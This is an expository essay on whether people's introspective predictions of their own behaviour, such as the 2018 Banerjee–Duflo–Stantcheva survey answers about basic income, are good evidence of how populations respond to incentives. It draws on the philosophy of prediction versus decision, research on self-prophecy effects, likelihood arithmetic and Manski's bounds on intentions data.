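# Introspection as evidence of how people would act if incentives changed

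## The question and a survey that raises it

Introspection is the examination of one's own mind. People use it to predict what they would do if incentives changed. Someone who hears that higher taxes make people work less may consider their own case, find no wish to work less, and conclude that the claim is wrong. They are then treating their own answer as evidence about people in general. How good that evidence is depends on how well people predict their own behaviour when pay, prices or penalties change, and on how much one person's behaviour can show about everyone else's.

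In the autumn of 2018 the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 10,000 Americans. They asked half of them how other people respond, or should respond, to changes in taxes, benefits and job prospects, and asked the other half the same questions about themselves. Banerjee and Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, reported the results in an October 2019 New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Nobel Laureates*. Two of the questions concerned a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes.

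| Situation | Half asked about other people | Half asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income of $13,000 a year, no strings attached | 49% said "many people" would stop working | 12% said they would stop working |
| Unemployed, with a job available 200 miles away | 62% said the person should move | 52% said they would move; among those actually unemployed, 32% |
| Medicaid without a work requirement | 60% thought it discourages beneficiaries from working | 13% said they would probably work less |
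| A rise in taxes | 50% expected at least some people to stop working | 72% said it would "not at all" lead them to stop |

The middle column gives the share of respondents who held an opinion about other people, and the right column gives the share who made a statement about their own conduct. Banerjee and Duflo summed up the contrast in their respondents' voice: "Everyone else responds to incentives, but I don't." They argue more broadly that financial incentives are much weaker than economists and policymakers tend to assume. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of what people did. In the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s, for instance, the organisers guaranteed families a minimum income and withdrew part of it as earnings rose, and men's working hours fell by less than 10 percent. Banerjee and Duflo propose that status, dignity and social connections matter more to people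 than money does. On this reading, the respondents were fairly accurate about themselves but mistaken about other people. Slate Star Codex's *Financial Incentives Are Weaker Than Social Incentives But Very Important Anyway* (2019) and Econlib's *Duflo and Banerjee's Deficient Thinking on Incentives, Part II* disputed this reading.

Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, had reported the same contrast two decades earlier. In three laboratory studies and one field study, people predicted that others care more than they do about pay and job security, and less about learning new things. Heath called this the extrinsic incentives bias and found that it can be separated from the ordinary tendency to think well of oneself.

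The newspaper essay draws on a research paper that is hard to find. In the *Notes* to their book *Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019), Banerjee and Duflo cite it as "Me and Everyone Else: Do People Think Like Economists?", an unpublished 2019 MIT manuscript that they wrote with Stantcheva. The second half of the title refers to ten questions that the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business had asked a panel of about 40 prominent economists. Duflo and Banerjee (2019), in *If we're serious about changing the world*, explain that they asked 10,000 Americans the same questions, apparently in the same survey as the others. The public and the panel disagreed sharply on most of them, and telling people what the economists thought did not change their minds. The manuscript seems to have remained unpublished. Duflo (2026) does not list it among the publications and working papers in a curriculum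 vitae of May 2026, and Banerjee (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, has no entry for it from 2019 onwards. Readers of the essay therefore have the percentages and a paraphrase of the questions, but not the sampling method, the full list of possible answers or the margins of error.

### Self-knowledge and inference

An answer such as "I would keep working" raises two questions. The first is whether people know what they would do, that is, whether the 12 percent would really stop and the other 88 percent would really stay. The second is whether a person's answer, if correct, counts for or against a claim about the population, such as "many people would stop working." People easily confuse these questions because someone who is sure what they would do tends to feel that they have also learned something about what others would do.

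A survey can correctly predict how many people will stop working even if many respondents misjudge themselves, and it can be well off even if most respondents predict their own conduct correctly. Suppose 1,000 people answer in the survey's proportions, so that 120 say they would stop working and 880 do not. If 60 of the 120 keep their jobs when the money arrives and 60 of the 880 leave theirs, then 120 people have misjudged themselves, including half of those who expected to stop. But the errors cancel, and exactly 120 people stop, as the survey implied. Now suppose instead that all 120 stop as they said they would, and 44 of the 880 stop too. More than 95 percent of the group predicted their own conduct correctly, but 164 people stop, over a third more than the survey implied.

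### Terms

An incentive is a consequence attached to an action, such as pay, a price, a tax or a parking fine, that makes the action more or less attractive. A self-prediction is a person's statement of how they will act, or would act under stated conditions, such as "If petrol doubled in price I would take the bus." A general claim is about the behaviour of a population, such as "People drive less when petrol costs more."

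The usual measure of whether a general claim holds is the average effect, the change in a population's mean behaviour that a change in incentives causes. If a rise in the price of petrol cuts the average distance a town's residents drive from 100 miles a week to 96, the average effect is a fall of four miles a week, whatever any particular driver did. Often a few people produce most of the effect. A marginal person is someone so close to indifferent that a small change in incentives alters what they do. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a night shift that nobody will take at normal pay. When the manager offers double, only one employee has to accept.

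A shopper who tells an interviewer that they prefer free-range eggs states one preference, and reveals another by buying the cheaper eggs. Economists generally trust revealed preference more. Stantcheva, in *Surveys for Economic Research*, calls it "our holy grail", but points out that suitable data are often lacking and that only surveys can show perceptions, beliefs and reasoning. There are no choices to observe under a national basic income that no government has introduced, so a researcher has to ask people, run a trial or argue from something similar. Answers about an imagined choice can differ from choices with real consequences, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. For example, a colleague might say they would give $20 towards a leaving present and then give $10. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra sum that a person spends within a given time, so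 someone who spends $300 of a $1,000 bonus within three months has a marginal propensity to consume of 0.3 over that period. Researchers can ask people in advance what theirs will be and compare the answers with what they spend.

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. Banerjee and Duflo (2025), in *A guaranteed income won't stop people from wanting to work*, describe a form of it that worries behavioural economists, in which a person with a guaranteed income takes time off now although working would have built the skills for a better job later. Naivety means underestimating one's own future present bias. Someone is naive in this sense if they decide on Sunday to begin their tax return on Monday, put it off, and on Monday evening are just as confident about Tuesday. Such a person can introspect sincerely and still be wrong about what they will do, because on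 Sunday they do not feel the temptation to rest that they will feel on Monday evening.

### Familiar conditions and changed ones

Most everyday self-predictions concern familiar conditions, and many are easy. A nurse who expects to be at work next Tuesday has worked hundreds of Tuesdays and only needs to assume that the pattern will continue. The pattern is weaker evidence of what the nurse would do with an unconditional $13,000 a year for life, because the nurse has never had that income. On every one of those Tuesdays, the nurse needed the wage to pay the rent. Habit, liking for the job and loyalty to colleagues were always present too, so the record cannot show which of these motives kept the nurse coming to work.

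Hardly anyone has been in the situation the question asks about. The exceptions include the 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years in a study by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. Everyone else has to reason from a partly similar experience, such as a long holiday, parental leave or an unexpected bonus, and judge how similar it is.

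When the survey asked about moving for a job 200 miles away, employed respondents had to imagine both losing their jobs and getting the offer, while unemployed respondents had to imagine only the offer. Among the unemployed, 32 percent said they would move, compared with 52 percent of the whole sample. Perhaps the unemployed knew better what a move would involve. They may also have had less money for one or stronger reasons to stay, in which case both groups could have been right about themselves. The percentages alone do not show which of these explanations apply.

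An incentive that applies to everyone also changes how the people around you behave. Slate Star Codex gives the example of music piracy, where nobody could enforce the rules effectively. Perhaps only a few people copied music at first, then more did, until teenagers came to see it as normal. Someone who asked themselves at the start whether they would take music without paying could have described their conscience accurately and still been wrong about what they would do five years later, because that conscience was formed under the older custom. The same may be true of work under a basic income, since people who imagine receiving one usually picture the money arriving in their own account while their friends, spouse and neighbours go on as before.

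### Recalling, imagining and deciding

A person may answer "I would not" after recalling how they acted in the past, imagining the situation or deciding on the spot. An interviewer who records only the answer cannot tell which of these the person did.

Someone who answers from memory treats themselves much as an observer would. Asked whether they would move 200 miles for a job, they remember that they once turned down a post in another city, or have already moved twice for work, and expect to do the same again. This works only if the remembered occasion resembles the new one and the memory is accurate. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (Adamo and Cantarella, 2026) suggests caution about the accuracy of memory for wages and work. It combined an experiment, in which workers counted emojis for pay, with records from the platform where the same people worked and with the workers' own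 reports. In their actual work, they responded to expected wage changes just as they did in the experiment, but much less to unexpected ones. Adamo and Cantarella attribute part of the discrepancy to errors of recall, and argue that inattention causes both these errors and the weak response. If they are right, people's memories are least reliable for the occasions when an incentive changed and they failed to notice, and a fair account of how they respond to incentives has to include those occasions.

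People can imagine a situation that has no precedent and observe what they seem inclined to do in it. *Time Use with Basic Income* (Linek 2020) surveyed 72,134 people in Germany and asked some of them to picture a specific basic income and say how they intended to change the time they gave to seven kinds of activity. The others reported their intentions for their present circumstances. This comparison group is needed because someone who already means to exercise more this year would say so with or without a basic income. Only the difference between the groups can be put down to the imagined money. The size of the payment strongly affected people's intentions, so respondents were attending to the imagined scene and not simply repeating their existing plans. But Linek measured only intentions, not how closely people's conduct would follow them. An imagined scene also has less detail than a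 real one. It may include the money but leave out the fourth month at home, or the first bill that the money does not cover.

Deciding on the spot is different because the person need not consult any evidence about themselves. They may never have thought about a job 200 miles away until the interviewer mentioned it. They consider the pay, the children's school and a mother who lives nearby, and decide against moving. They report a choice they have just made, and the report will be accurate if they stick to that choice when a real offer arrives. A friend might object that they have already moved for work three times. That is good evidence, and in familiar conditions it might settle the matter, but the person can accept it and reply that this time they have decided to stay.

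## Philosophical arguments: is "I would not" a prediction or a decision?

A friend who points to a person's three earlier moves may agree about all the facts with that person, who has decided to stay. The friend is asking whether the person will move, a question anyone can ask about anyone, and answers it by looking for evidence. The person is asking whether to move, and settles it by weighing the pay against the children's school. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) distinguishes predictions from decisions by these two questions and the considerations that bear on each. In its example, a player may expect to lose a match because the opponent is stronger, or because the player has decided to throw it. The player expects the same result in both cases, but bases that expectation on evidence in the first and on a decision in the second.

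"I would not" can be a prediction or a decision, and the two go wrong in different ways. If a prediction fails, the person has misjudged the evidence about themselves, but someone who decides and then does otherwise may have changed their mind or given in without misjudging anything.

### Knowing an action by deciding on it

Several philosophers hold that people normally know their future actions by deciding on them, without observing themselves. The modern discussion begins with Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the justification, if any, that people give for them. A passenger who says "I am going to be sick" is estimating what will happen, and would defend the estimate by mentioning nausea. Someone who says "I am going for a walk" is expressing an intention, and would explain what the walk is for. Anscombe thought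 introspection useless for explaining intention.

In an interview with Marshall, *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić gives the example of a customer who knows they will have an espresso because they have decided to have one. A detective who had watched the customer for weeks might know it too, but only from the customer's past behavior. Anscombe called the customer's kind of knowledge practical knowledge.

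In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Hampshire and Hart argued that people who have made up their minds can be certain of what they will do without relying on evidence. On their account, someone who predicts their own action from evidence alone is treating it as partly out of their control. Richard Moran extended the idea to beliefs and other attitudes in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argued that people usually find out what they intend by considering what to do, and that someone who could learn it only by studying their own behaviour, as a therapist might, would be estranged from their own mind.

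An official who says "I would not take the bribe" will probably explain, if asked why, that bribery is corrupt. That is a reason to refuse bribes, but it is hardly evidence that this official will refuse one. An official making a prediction would cite evidence, such as having already refused money from three contractors. By Anscombe's test, the first official has expressed a resolve. The resolve is sincere as long as the official has settled the matter and means to act accordingly. Some officials who later took bribes presumably said the same thing in their first week and meant it. To use the resolve as evidence, a researcher would need to know how often people keep such resolves, which the official's sincerity does not show.

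### Resolving against a poor record

People sometimes resolve to do something that their record suggests they won't do. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić 2013) describes the problem this raises for promises. People seem insincere if they promise something while believing that they may well not do it, and irrational if they believe, despite the evidence, that they will. Marušić's answer, developed further in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), is that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it help determine what we may rationally believe about whether we will do it. We can therefore sometimes rationally believe, against the evidence, that we will succeed.

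Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, consider a marathon that allots its places by lottery. A runner has an 80 percent chance of getting a place and, given a place, an 80 percent chance of running the race. A well-informed bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but the runner cannot treat them alike. The runner has no control over the draw and can only plan around it, by thinking "If I get a place, I will run." Whether to run is the runner's own decision, and it makes no sense to decide to run on condition that one runs. A runner who treated both as chances would also have an incoherent view of the future, in which they will run the race and there is a 20 percent chance that they will not.

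Marušić and Schwenkler want the runner to take the 20 percent as a measure of difficulty, and Marušić says in the interview that people who ignored such information would be "stupid". It is a reason to ask whether the race is worth the effort, to join a training group, and to prepare for mornings when staying in bed seems better. Using it as a forecast would be a mistake, because the runner would be treating as already fixed something they are still deciding. Marušić and Schwenkler also concede that the 20 percent prevents the runner from *knowing* that they will run. Similarly, someone who often makes slips in long calculations does not know that their answer is right once they consider how often they go wrong, even when their working is perfect.

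Hieronymi agrees that a record of weakness should affect people's plans, but thinks it can also support a prediction. She points out that in ordinary life people predict and decide about the same thing without trouble. Someone may be certain that they will marry their partner, on the same grounds that make their best friend certain of it, and still have to decide. A whistleblower may go public partly because they are confident that their resolve will hold. She argues that if people can use evidence of their own steadiness, evidence of weakness cannot be objectionable simply because it is evidence.

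Her example of weakness is Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, who has good reason to write a review but knows from experience that he will not. She recommends that he either change the prediction, for example by making a side bet that he loses if he delays, or decline the invitation. She thinks it would be irresponsible for him merely to strengthen his resolve, writing that "resistance can be recommended only to the strong."

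Precautions are also a problem for Marušić. Suppose a gambler can pay to have the local casinos turn them away. Paying clearly makes sense if the gambler thinks they will probably go back otherwise. If they think only that staying away will take effort, they could reasonably make the effort and keep the money. The more a precaution costs, the more the case for it depends on the chance of failing without it, and estimating that chance is making a prediction.

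### A smoker after four failed attempts

A smoker has tried to quit four times, has failed each time, and now says "I would quit if the price doubled."

If Anscombe, Hampshire and Hart are right about decisions, a smoker who has weighed the expense and decided to quit can say "I would quit" without citing any evidence. The four failures are not reasons to go on smoking, so they do not count against the decision. Marušić and Schwenkler would let the smoker believe that they would quit, provided the smoker has faced how hard it will be and planned for it, perhaps with nicotine patches, but would not let the smoker claim to know it. Their view also requires that quitting be up to the smoker. Marušić holds that temptation does not remove our control, because people who give in choose to. How far that is true of addiction is open to dispute, and the more a craving resembles an injured ankle, the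 less his argument helps the smoker.

Someone who thinks belief should follow the evidence would start by counting the smoker's past attempts. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, and before the first attempt the smoker thought all possible values of that chance equally likely. After four failures, the smoker should put the chance of success on the fifth attempt at one in six. They may have good grounds for a higher figure, since none of the four attempts took place at the doubled price. But if they felt just as determined the last four times, feeling determined now is no reason to raise it.

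Hieronymi would accept that a smoker can predict a relapse and still ask whether to quit. She would want the smoker to find an arrangement that makes the prediction more hopeful, such as giving a friend $500 to keep if the smoker starts again. Until they find one, they may believe they would probably fail.

These philosophers disagree about what the smoker may believe, but this hardly affects what an economist should conclude from the smoker's statement. Even Marušić and Schwenkler expect the bookmaker to set the odds by the evidence, and a health ministry estimating the effect of a tobacco tax is in the bookmaker's position. So is a smoker who reasons, "I would carry on, so prices cannot matter much." This smoker is using their own case to find out how people respond to prices, rather than deciding whether to smoke, so they should give their record full weight as evidence.

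### Deciding now about an unfamiliar situation

Nearly every answer about changed incentives is conditional, as the smoker's is, but a conditional answer can still express a decision. The runner can decide today to run if they get a place. Marušić and Schwenkler, drawing on the philosopher Luca Ferrero, add that most intentions have unstated conditions. The runner does not intend to run on an injured ankle or during a family emergency. But the intention does not depend on whether the runner will still feel like running, because a mere wish to skip the race, unlike an injury, is not a reason to stay at home. Someone who makes the plan depend on that wish has decided only to start training and see how they feel.

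A firm decision is a strange kind of evidence about how someone would respond to incentives. A person who has really decided does not allow for the possibility that they will later just want something else, but incentives often work by changing what people want. An official who has ruled out bribes has weighed the money in the abstract, but has probably not allowed for how they will feel after it has been on the table for an hour. An observer would particularly want to know how likely the official is to give in at that point, and a firm "I would not" leaves this out.

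To decide, people must also be able to weigh the reasons in advance. The smoker knows what cigarettes cost and can work out how doubling the price would affect the household budget. Someone asked about a basic income would have to weigh years of free weekdays without having experienced them. Hieronymi imagines a person whose best friend is confident that the person will adopt a child. The person trusts the friend and predicts that they will adopt, but has not decided to, because they do not yet see the reasons as the friend expects them to. Many people asked about a basic income may be in the same position, but without a well-informed friend. They can only guess what they would decide, and that guess is a prediction, so evidence is relevant to it.

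A decision about a situation that may never arise also has little effect on a person's other plans. In the interview, Marušić quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intentions as parts of plans that, together with our beliefs, form a consistent model of the future. A runner who intends to run keeps the weekend free, but a respondent who "would not" move for a job that nobody has offered has nothing to arrange or cancel. Because the answer affects so little, even the respondent may find it hard to say whether they have made a decision or expressed an opinion about themselves.

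### The dispute over introspection

When people predict what they would do by imagining a situation, they rely on introspection to know how they feel about it. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that most people introspect badly. Others, including the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whom he cites, had already shown that people often do not know why they made a choice. Schwitzgebel questions people's knowledge of their present conscious experience, where introspection is considered most reliable.

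One of Schwitzgebel's cases is eyesight. Most people he asks believe they see a fairly wide area of their desk clearly at any one moment. In a test devised by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, you look straight ahead, hold a playing card at arm's length just out of view, and slowly bring it towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre it must come before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye sees sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel accepts that the test by itself concerns what people can see, not what their experience is like, but he suspects they are wrong about both. When they wonder whether the stapler is clear, they look at it, then do the same with the pen, and conclude that everything was clear all along.

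People could make a similar mistake about incentives. Someone who wonders whether they would still want to work under a basic income may notice that they want to work now and conclude that they still would, even though they want to work now because they need the pay. Schwitzgebel's other main case, emotion, is closer to such questions. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but he admits that she is usually right. He also doubts that people know much about what gives them pleasure, which weakens answers like "I would stay because I enjoy the job."

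Schwitzgebel's argument weakens predictions less when they do not depend on describing a feeling. A nurse can predict next Tuesday's shift without being able to say what contentment feels like. He also accepts that some judgements about experience, such as that one is seeing red, are as secure as anyone could reasonably want.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has long claimed that economists undervalue introspection. In January 2007 his colleague Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *We don't know our own conscious experience* quoted several of Schwitzgebel's papers, including one on the common belief in the 1950s that people dream mainly in black and white. Caplan's *The Philosophy of Introspection* appears to be a reply to that post. Caplan argues that there is a core of claims about our own minds that we cannot get wrong, because in many cases there is no difference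 between seeming to have a mental state and having it. If it seems to him that he is tasting something sweet or thinking about an elephant, then he is. Schwitzgebel regards infallible judgements of this sort as trivial, because the judgement makes itself true.

Caplan's defence covers the smoker's statement about the present, "It seems to me now that I would quit at double the price", but it does not extend to conditional predictions such as "I would quit at double the price." It can seem to the smoker that they would quit when in fact they would not. Caplan lists three kinds of claim about mental states that can be wrong, and the smoker's reasoning may well draw on all of them: memories ("the cravings were mild last time"), generalisations ("I get stubborn about money") and causal claims ("the price would make me stop").

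Fallible evidence can still be good evidence. In *Behaviorism in Economics*, published on Bet On It, Caplan writes that he knows by introspection that his beliefs affect his behaviour. This causal claim is so general that it is hard to imagine it being false. The smoker's claim could easily be false because it is about a specific price and a specific result.

Introspection can also help where the record of past behaviour misleads. On his blog Mainly Macro (2013), the economist Simon Wren-Lewis illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects the farmer to feed it every morning, until one day he wrings its neck. Wren-Lewis suggests that if the chicken had been an economist, it would have asked why it would feed chickens if it were the farmer, and might have guessed that he planned to kill it. Asking this question reveals a motive that the record of feeding does not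 show, but not how strong that motive is or how many farmers share it. Zizzo (2004), in *Introspection and intuition in the decision sciences*, takes a similar view of economic theorists, who often justify their models by introspection. He thinks it is useful for generating ideas, but warns that it can become "a comfortable illusion".

### When predicting an action changes it

So far the prediction and the action have been separate events. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported experiments in which one seemed to influence the other. Some people first predicted whether they would agree to a request, and later received it. A control group received the request without having made a prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results:

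| Request | Agreed, without predicting | Predicted that they would agree | Agreed, after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect money for a cancer charity for three hours | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the American national anthem over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |

The people who made predictions greatly overestimated their charity and how likely they were to refuse the other two requests, judging by how the control group behaved. But their predictions were fairly accurate about what they themselves went on to do. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. His samples were small, with 91 people in the charity experiment and 36 in the one about essays. Spangenberg and Greenwald concluded from 11 such tests that predicting changes behaviour mainly when people lack the experience to predict their own conduct confidently. People usually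 lack that experience when asked about a new incentive.

In an experiment with 56 students before the 1984 presidential election, all those who made a prediction said they would vote, and 87 percent did, compared with 62 percent of the control group. Larger studies have found much smaller effects. Gerber, Orlich and Smith repeated the exercise with 1,160 registered voters before a primary election in 2000. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, making a prediction had no significant effect on turnout among either frequent or infrequent past voters.

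*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people to state an intention or predict their behaviour raised that behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations on average, or 0.15 after a correction for unpublished studies. Unlike Spangenberg and Greenwald, Wood and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the effect depended on people's experience of the behaviour. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials on health and found an average effect of 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, with 59,053 participants, the effect was -0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These six deserve the most weight, because registration makes it harder to leave a disappointing result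 unpublished or to pick out a flattering one. They suggest that most self-predictions have little effect on what people go on to do.

Even so, a researcher who tests self-predictions should also observe people who have not made any. In Sherman's study, predictions about the charity were wrong by 17 percentage points when compared with the later behavior of the people who made them, but by 44 points when compared with the behavior of a control group that had made no predictions. The second comparison is more relevant to a policy such as doubling the tax on cigarettes, because almost none of the smokers who pay it will have told a researcher beforehand what they would do.

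## What one honest answer shows about a population

Suppose people could predict their own conduct perfectly and reported it honestly. Someone who answered "I would not change" when asked about a new incentive would be right, but that answer would still be very little evidence about how a population would respond.

### The weight of one "no"

Suppose that an incentive stops 4.1 percent of people working, about the size of the effect in a trial of a guaranteed income, and, for simplicity, that it leads nobody to start. A person picked at random then has a 0.959 probability of honestly answering "no change". If nobody responds to the incentive, that probability is 1, so the answer is 1/0.959, or about 1.04, times as likely. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio. One such answer should multiply the odds that nobody responds, rather than 4.1 percent, by this ratio. Someone who began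 by thinking the two claims equally likely should then put the chance that nobody responds at 51 percent.

If the people are independent random picks, the ratios multiply. It takes an unbroken run of 72 such answers to bring the odds to 20 to 1. If half of the people who would stop do not foresee it, and sincerely answer "no change", the probability of that answer rises to 0.9795 and the run has to reach 145. The same calculation for effects of other sizes, always against the rival claim that nobody would stop, gives these figures:

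| Share who would stop | Odds from one honest "no" | Unbroken run needed for 20 to 1 | Run needed if half of those who would stop do not foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 1 | 14 | 29 |
| 12% | 1.14 to 1 | 24 | 49 |
| 4.1% | 1.04 to 1 | 72 | 145 |
| 1% | 1.01 to 1 | 299 | 598 |

If five people honestly say they would keep working, that is good evidence against the claim that half the population would stop, which may be why introspection feels so persuasive. Someone who hears that "people will stop working" may take it to mean most people, or people like themselves, and their own answer is evidence against that claim. It is almost no evidence against the claim that one person in 25 would stop.

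One case can count for more if the person starts out knowing nothing. Suppose they treat every possible share of responders as equally likely, as the smoker did with the chance of quitting. Their best estimate of the share who would stop is then one half, and a single "no", which could be their own, lowers it to one third. The estimate moves this far only because they had so little evidence. Someone who starts with an estimate of 4.1 percent, and as much evidence as 100 earlier cases would give, should lower it only to 4.06 percent after the same answer.

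### Friends and colleagues

These calculations assume that people are picked at random, but people who want to check their own answer usually ask their friends. Suppose only parents of young children would stop working, they make up a fifth of the workforce, and 20.5 percent of them would stop. That is still 4.1 percent of the workforce. An engineer without children could ask 1,000 other childless workers and hear "no" every time. They would all say "no" whichever claim was true, so the likelihood ratio would stay at exactly 1.

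The negative income tax experiments of the 1970s produced a milder split of this kind. Banerjee and Duflo mention only that men's hours fell by less than 10 percent. David Henderson, an economist who replied to them on Econlib, points out that in the study they link to, husbands cut their hours by 5 percent and wives by 21 percent. A husband who generalized from what he and other husbands did would have badly underestimated the total reduction.

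Asking colleagues also leaves out anyone whom the existing incentives have already persuaded to stop working. Even a moderate resemblance between the people asked reduces how much their answers tell us about the population. Survey statisticians treat *n* answers collected in groups of *m* as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between members of the same group. If *r* is 0.2, then 100 answers from ten offices of ten people are equivalent to about 36 independent answers.

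### Marginal people

Most people can truthfully say that a basic income would not make them stop working, even if it would reduce the total number of people who work. We can picture this by giving each worker a threshold, the yearly unearned income at which they would stop. A teacher who loves the job might have a threshold of $200,000, while a warehouse worker with a bad back, three years from a pension, might have one of $11,000. A basic income of $13,000 would lead the warehouse worker to stop but not the teacher, who would have given the same answer about $5,000 or $50,000. The number of people who stop depends on how many thresholds are below $13,000, and the teacher can report only that their own is not.

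The teacher's confidence adds nothing either, because it shows only that their own threshold is far from the incentive in question. Someone whose threshold was $13,500 would hesitate, and a researcher would learn more from that hesitation. People who argue from introspection are probably far from the margin, since people are most sure what they would do when the incentive comes nowhere near changing their minds.

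A few people who would respond to a changed incentive are sometimes enough to determine the outcome. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a house without an alarm that 99.999 percent of people would never rob. In a city of a million, that leaves ten burglars, and the house gets robbed. Residents who say "I would not" are telling the truth, but it would take about 300,000 such answers in a row to favour "nobody would" over "one in 100,000 would" by 20 to 1.

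### What a share of "yes" answers can mean

People can't be sure how they will act next year if it depends on their health or on a job offer that has not come. At most, they can know the chance that they will act a certain way. The economist Charles Manski worked out how informative yes-or-no answers are if everyone knows this chance. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski 1989), whose argument appeared in a journal in 1990, assumes that people answer "yes" when their chance of doing something is at least one half, and "no" otherwise.

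Let *s* be the share who say "yes". Each of them has a chance of between one half and 1 of doing the thing, so between half of them and all of them will do it. The others have chances between 0 and one half, so between none of them and half of them will. Adding the groups together gives the limits for the whole population:

- lowest share: *s* × ½ + (1 − *s*) × 0 = *s*/2
- highest share: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × ½ = (1 + *s*)/2

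In the 2018 survey, 12 percent said they would stop working if they had a basic income. Even if everyone judged their own chances perfectly and said yes only when stopping was more likely than not, the share who would actually stop could be anything from 6 to 56 percent. The range is always 50 points wide, and asking more people does not narrow it. For example, two groups of 100 people could each give 12 yeses and 88 noes. If the 12 have a 70 percent chance of stopping and the 88 have a 5 percent chance, about 13 people will stop. If those chances are 55 and 40 percent, about 42 will.

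The same arithmetic applies to the question about moving 200 miles for a job. Among the unemployed, 32 percent said they would move, so the actual share could be anywhere from 16 to 66 percent. In the whole sample, 52 percent said so, which gives a range of 26 to 76 percent. The unemployed could therefore be more likely to move, even though a smaller share of them said they would.

A gap between what people say and what they do therefore does not prove that they misjudged themselves. Manski's simplest example is a population in which everyone has a 51 percent chance of doing something. Asked whether they will do it, all of them correctly answer "yes", the more likely outcome, and about half do it. He criticises economists for ignoring stated intentions because people so often don't act on them, and demographers for taking them at face value. In a 1970 American survey, 40.5 percent of the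 women said they intended to have more children, and 34.0 percent had more within five years. The demographers who reported this looked for something the women had failed to foresee, but women who judged their chances perfectly could have produced the same figures.

Manski also tested whether people do as well as his best case allows. In autumn 1973 researchers asked young Americans from the high school class of 1972 what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and later asked what they had done. The figures for men were:

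| Activity | Expected to do it | Range if men knew their chances | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic courses | 43% | 22–72% | 33% |
| Vocational or technical courses | 17% | 9–59% | 5% |
| Military service | 9% | 5–55% | 8% |
| Homemaking | 2% | 1–51% | 0.5% |

The academic and military figures fit, but only 16 percent of the men who expected to take vocational courses took one, when at least half should have if they had judged their chances correctly. The true share for a basic income could therefore lie outside the range of 6 to 56 percent if people misjudge their chances. It could also lie outside if the same unforeseen event, such as a recession, affected everybody at once, because the calculation assumes that people's luck is largely independent. Shoppers' behavior has fit such limits better. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*, derived similar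 upper and lower limits from stated buying intentions, and the actual shares of buyers in several data sets were consistent with them.

Asking for a percentage avoids the problem. If people know their chances and report them, the average of their answers is the expected share, with no 50-point range around it. The two imagined groups of 100 people would average 13 and 42 percent. According to Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Thomas Juster proposed this method for purchases in 1966 and found that stated chances predicted individual consumers' purchases better than yes-or-no answers did. When economists began asking such questions regularly in the 1990s, people were as willing to answer them as ordinary attitude questions and used the whole scale from 0 to 100, though many researchers had doubted that the public could do so.

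Stated chances can still be wrong. In 1994 male American workers put their chance of losing their jobs in the following year at 15 percent on average, and female workers put theirs at 21 percent. A year later 18 percent of each sex in a new sample said that they had been out of work and looking for a job at some point in those twelve months. That is close to the predictions, though the question was slightly different. But the same workers put their chance of being burgled at 16 to 17 percent, when the actual rate was 3 to 5 percent. Teenagers aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before 20 at 20 percent on average, against a historical rate of 0.4 percent. In both cases people overestimated the chance of a rare event. If they do the same with the chance that they would stop working, the average of their answers would make an effect of 4.1 percent look larger than it is.

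The wording also determines whether a researcher gets a prediction or a decision. Manski contrasts asking voters whom they expect to vote for with asking whom they would choose if the election were today. For example, a candidate might have a medical examination tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of being found healthy. A voter who mildly prefers this candidate if healthy, but would be appalled to elect them if seriously ill, should predict voting for them. If the election were today, before the examination, the same voter should choose the opponent. Manski prefers to forecast by asking what people expect to do. Someone who says "I would not stop working" after weighing the matter on the spot has instead answered the question about what they would choose today.

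### Responses that nobody reports

Even a complete and accurate set of answers can miss a change in behaviour. Suppose every worker reacts to a tax rise by working 4.1 percent less, which is about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day. The country loses as much labour as if 4.1 percent of its full-time workers had stopped working, but all of them can truthfully say that they would not stop. Few would notice that they were going home 20 minutes earlier.

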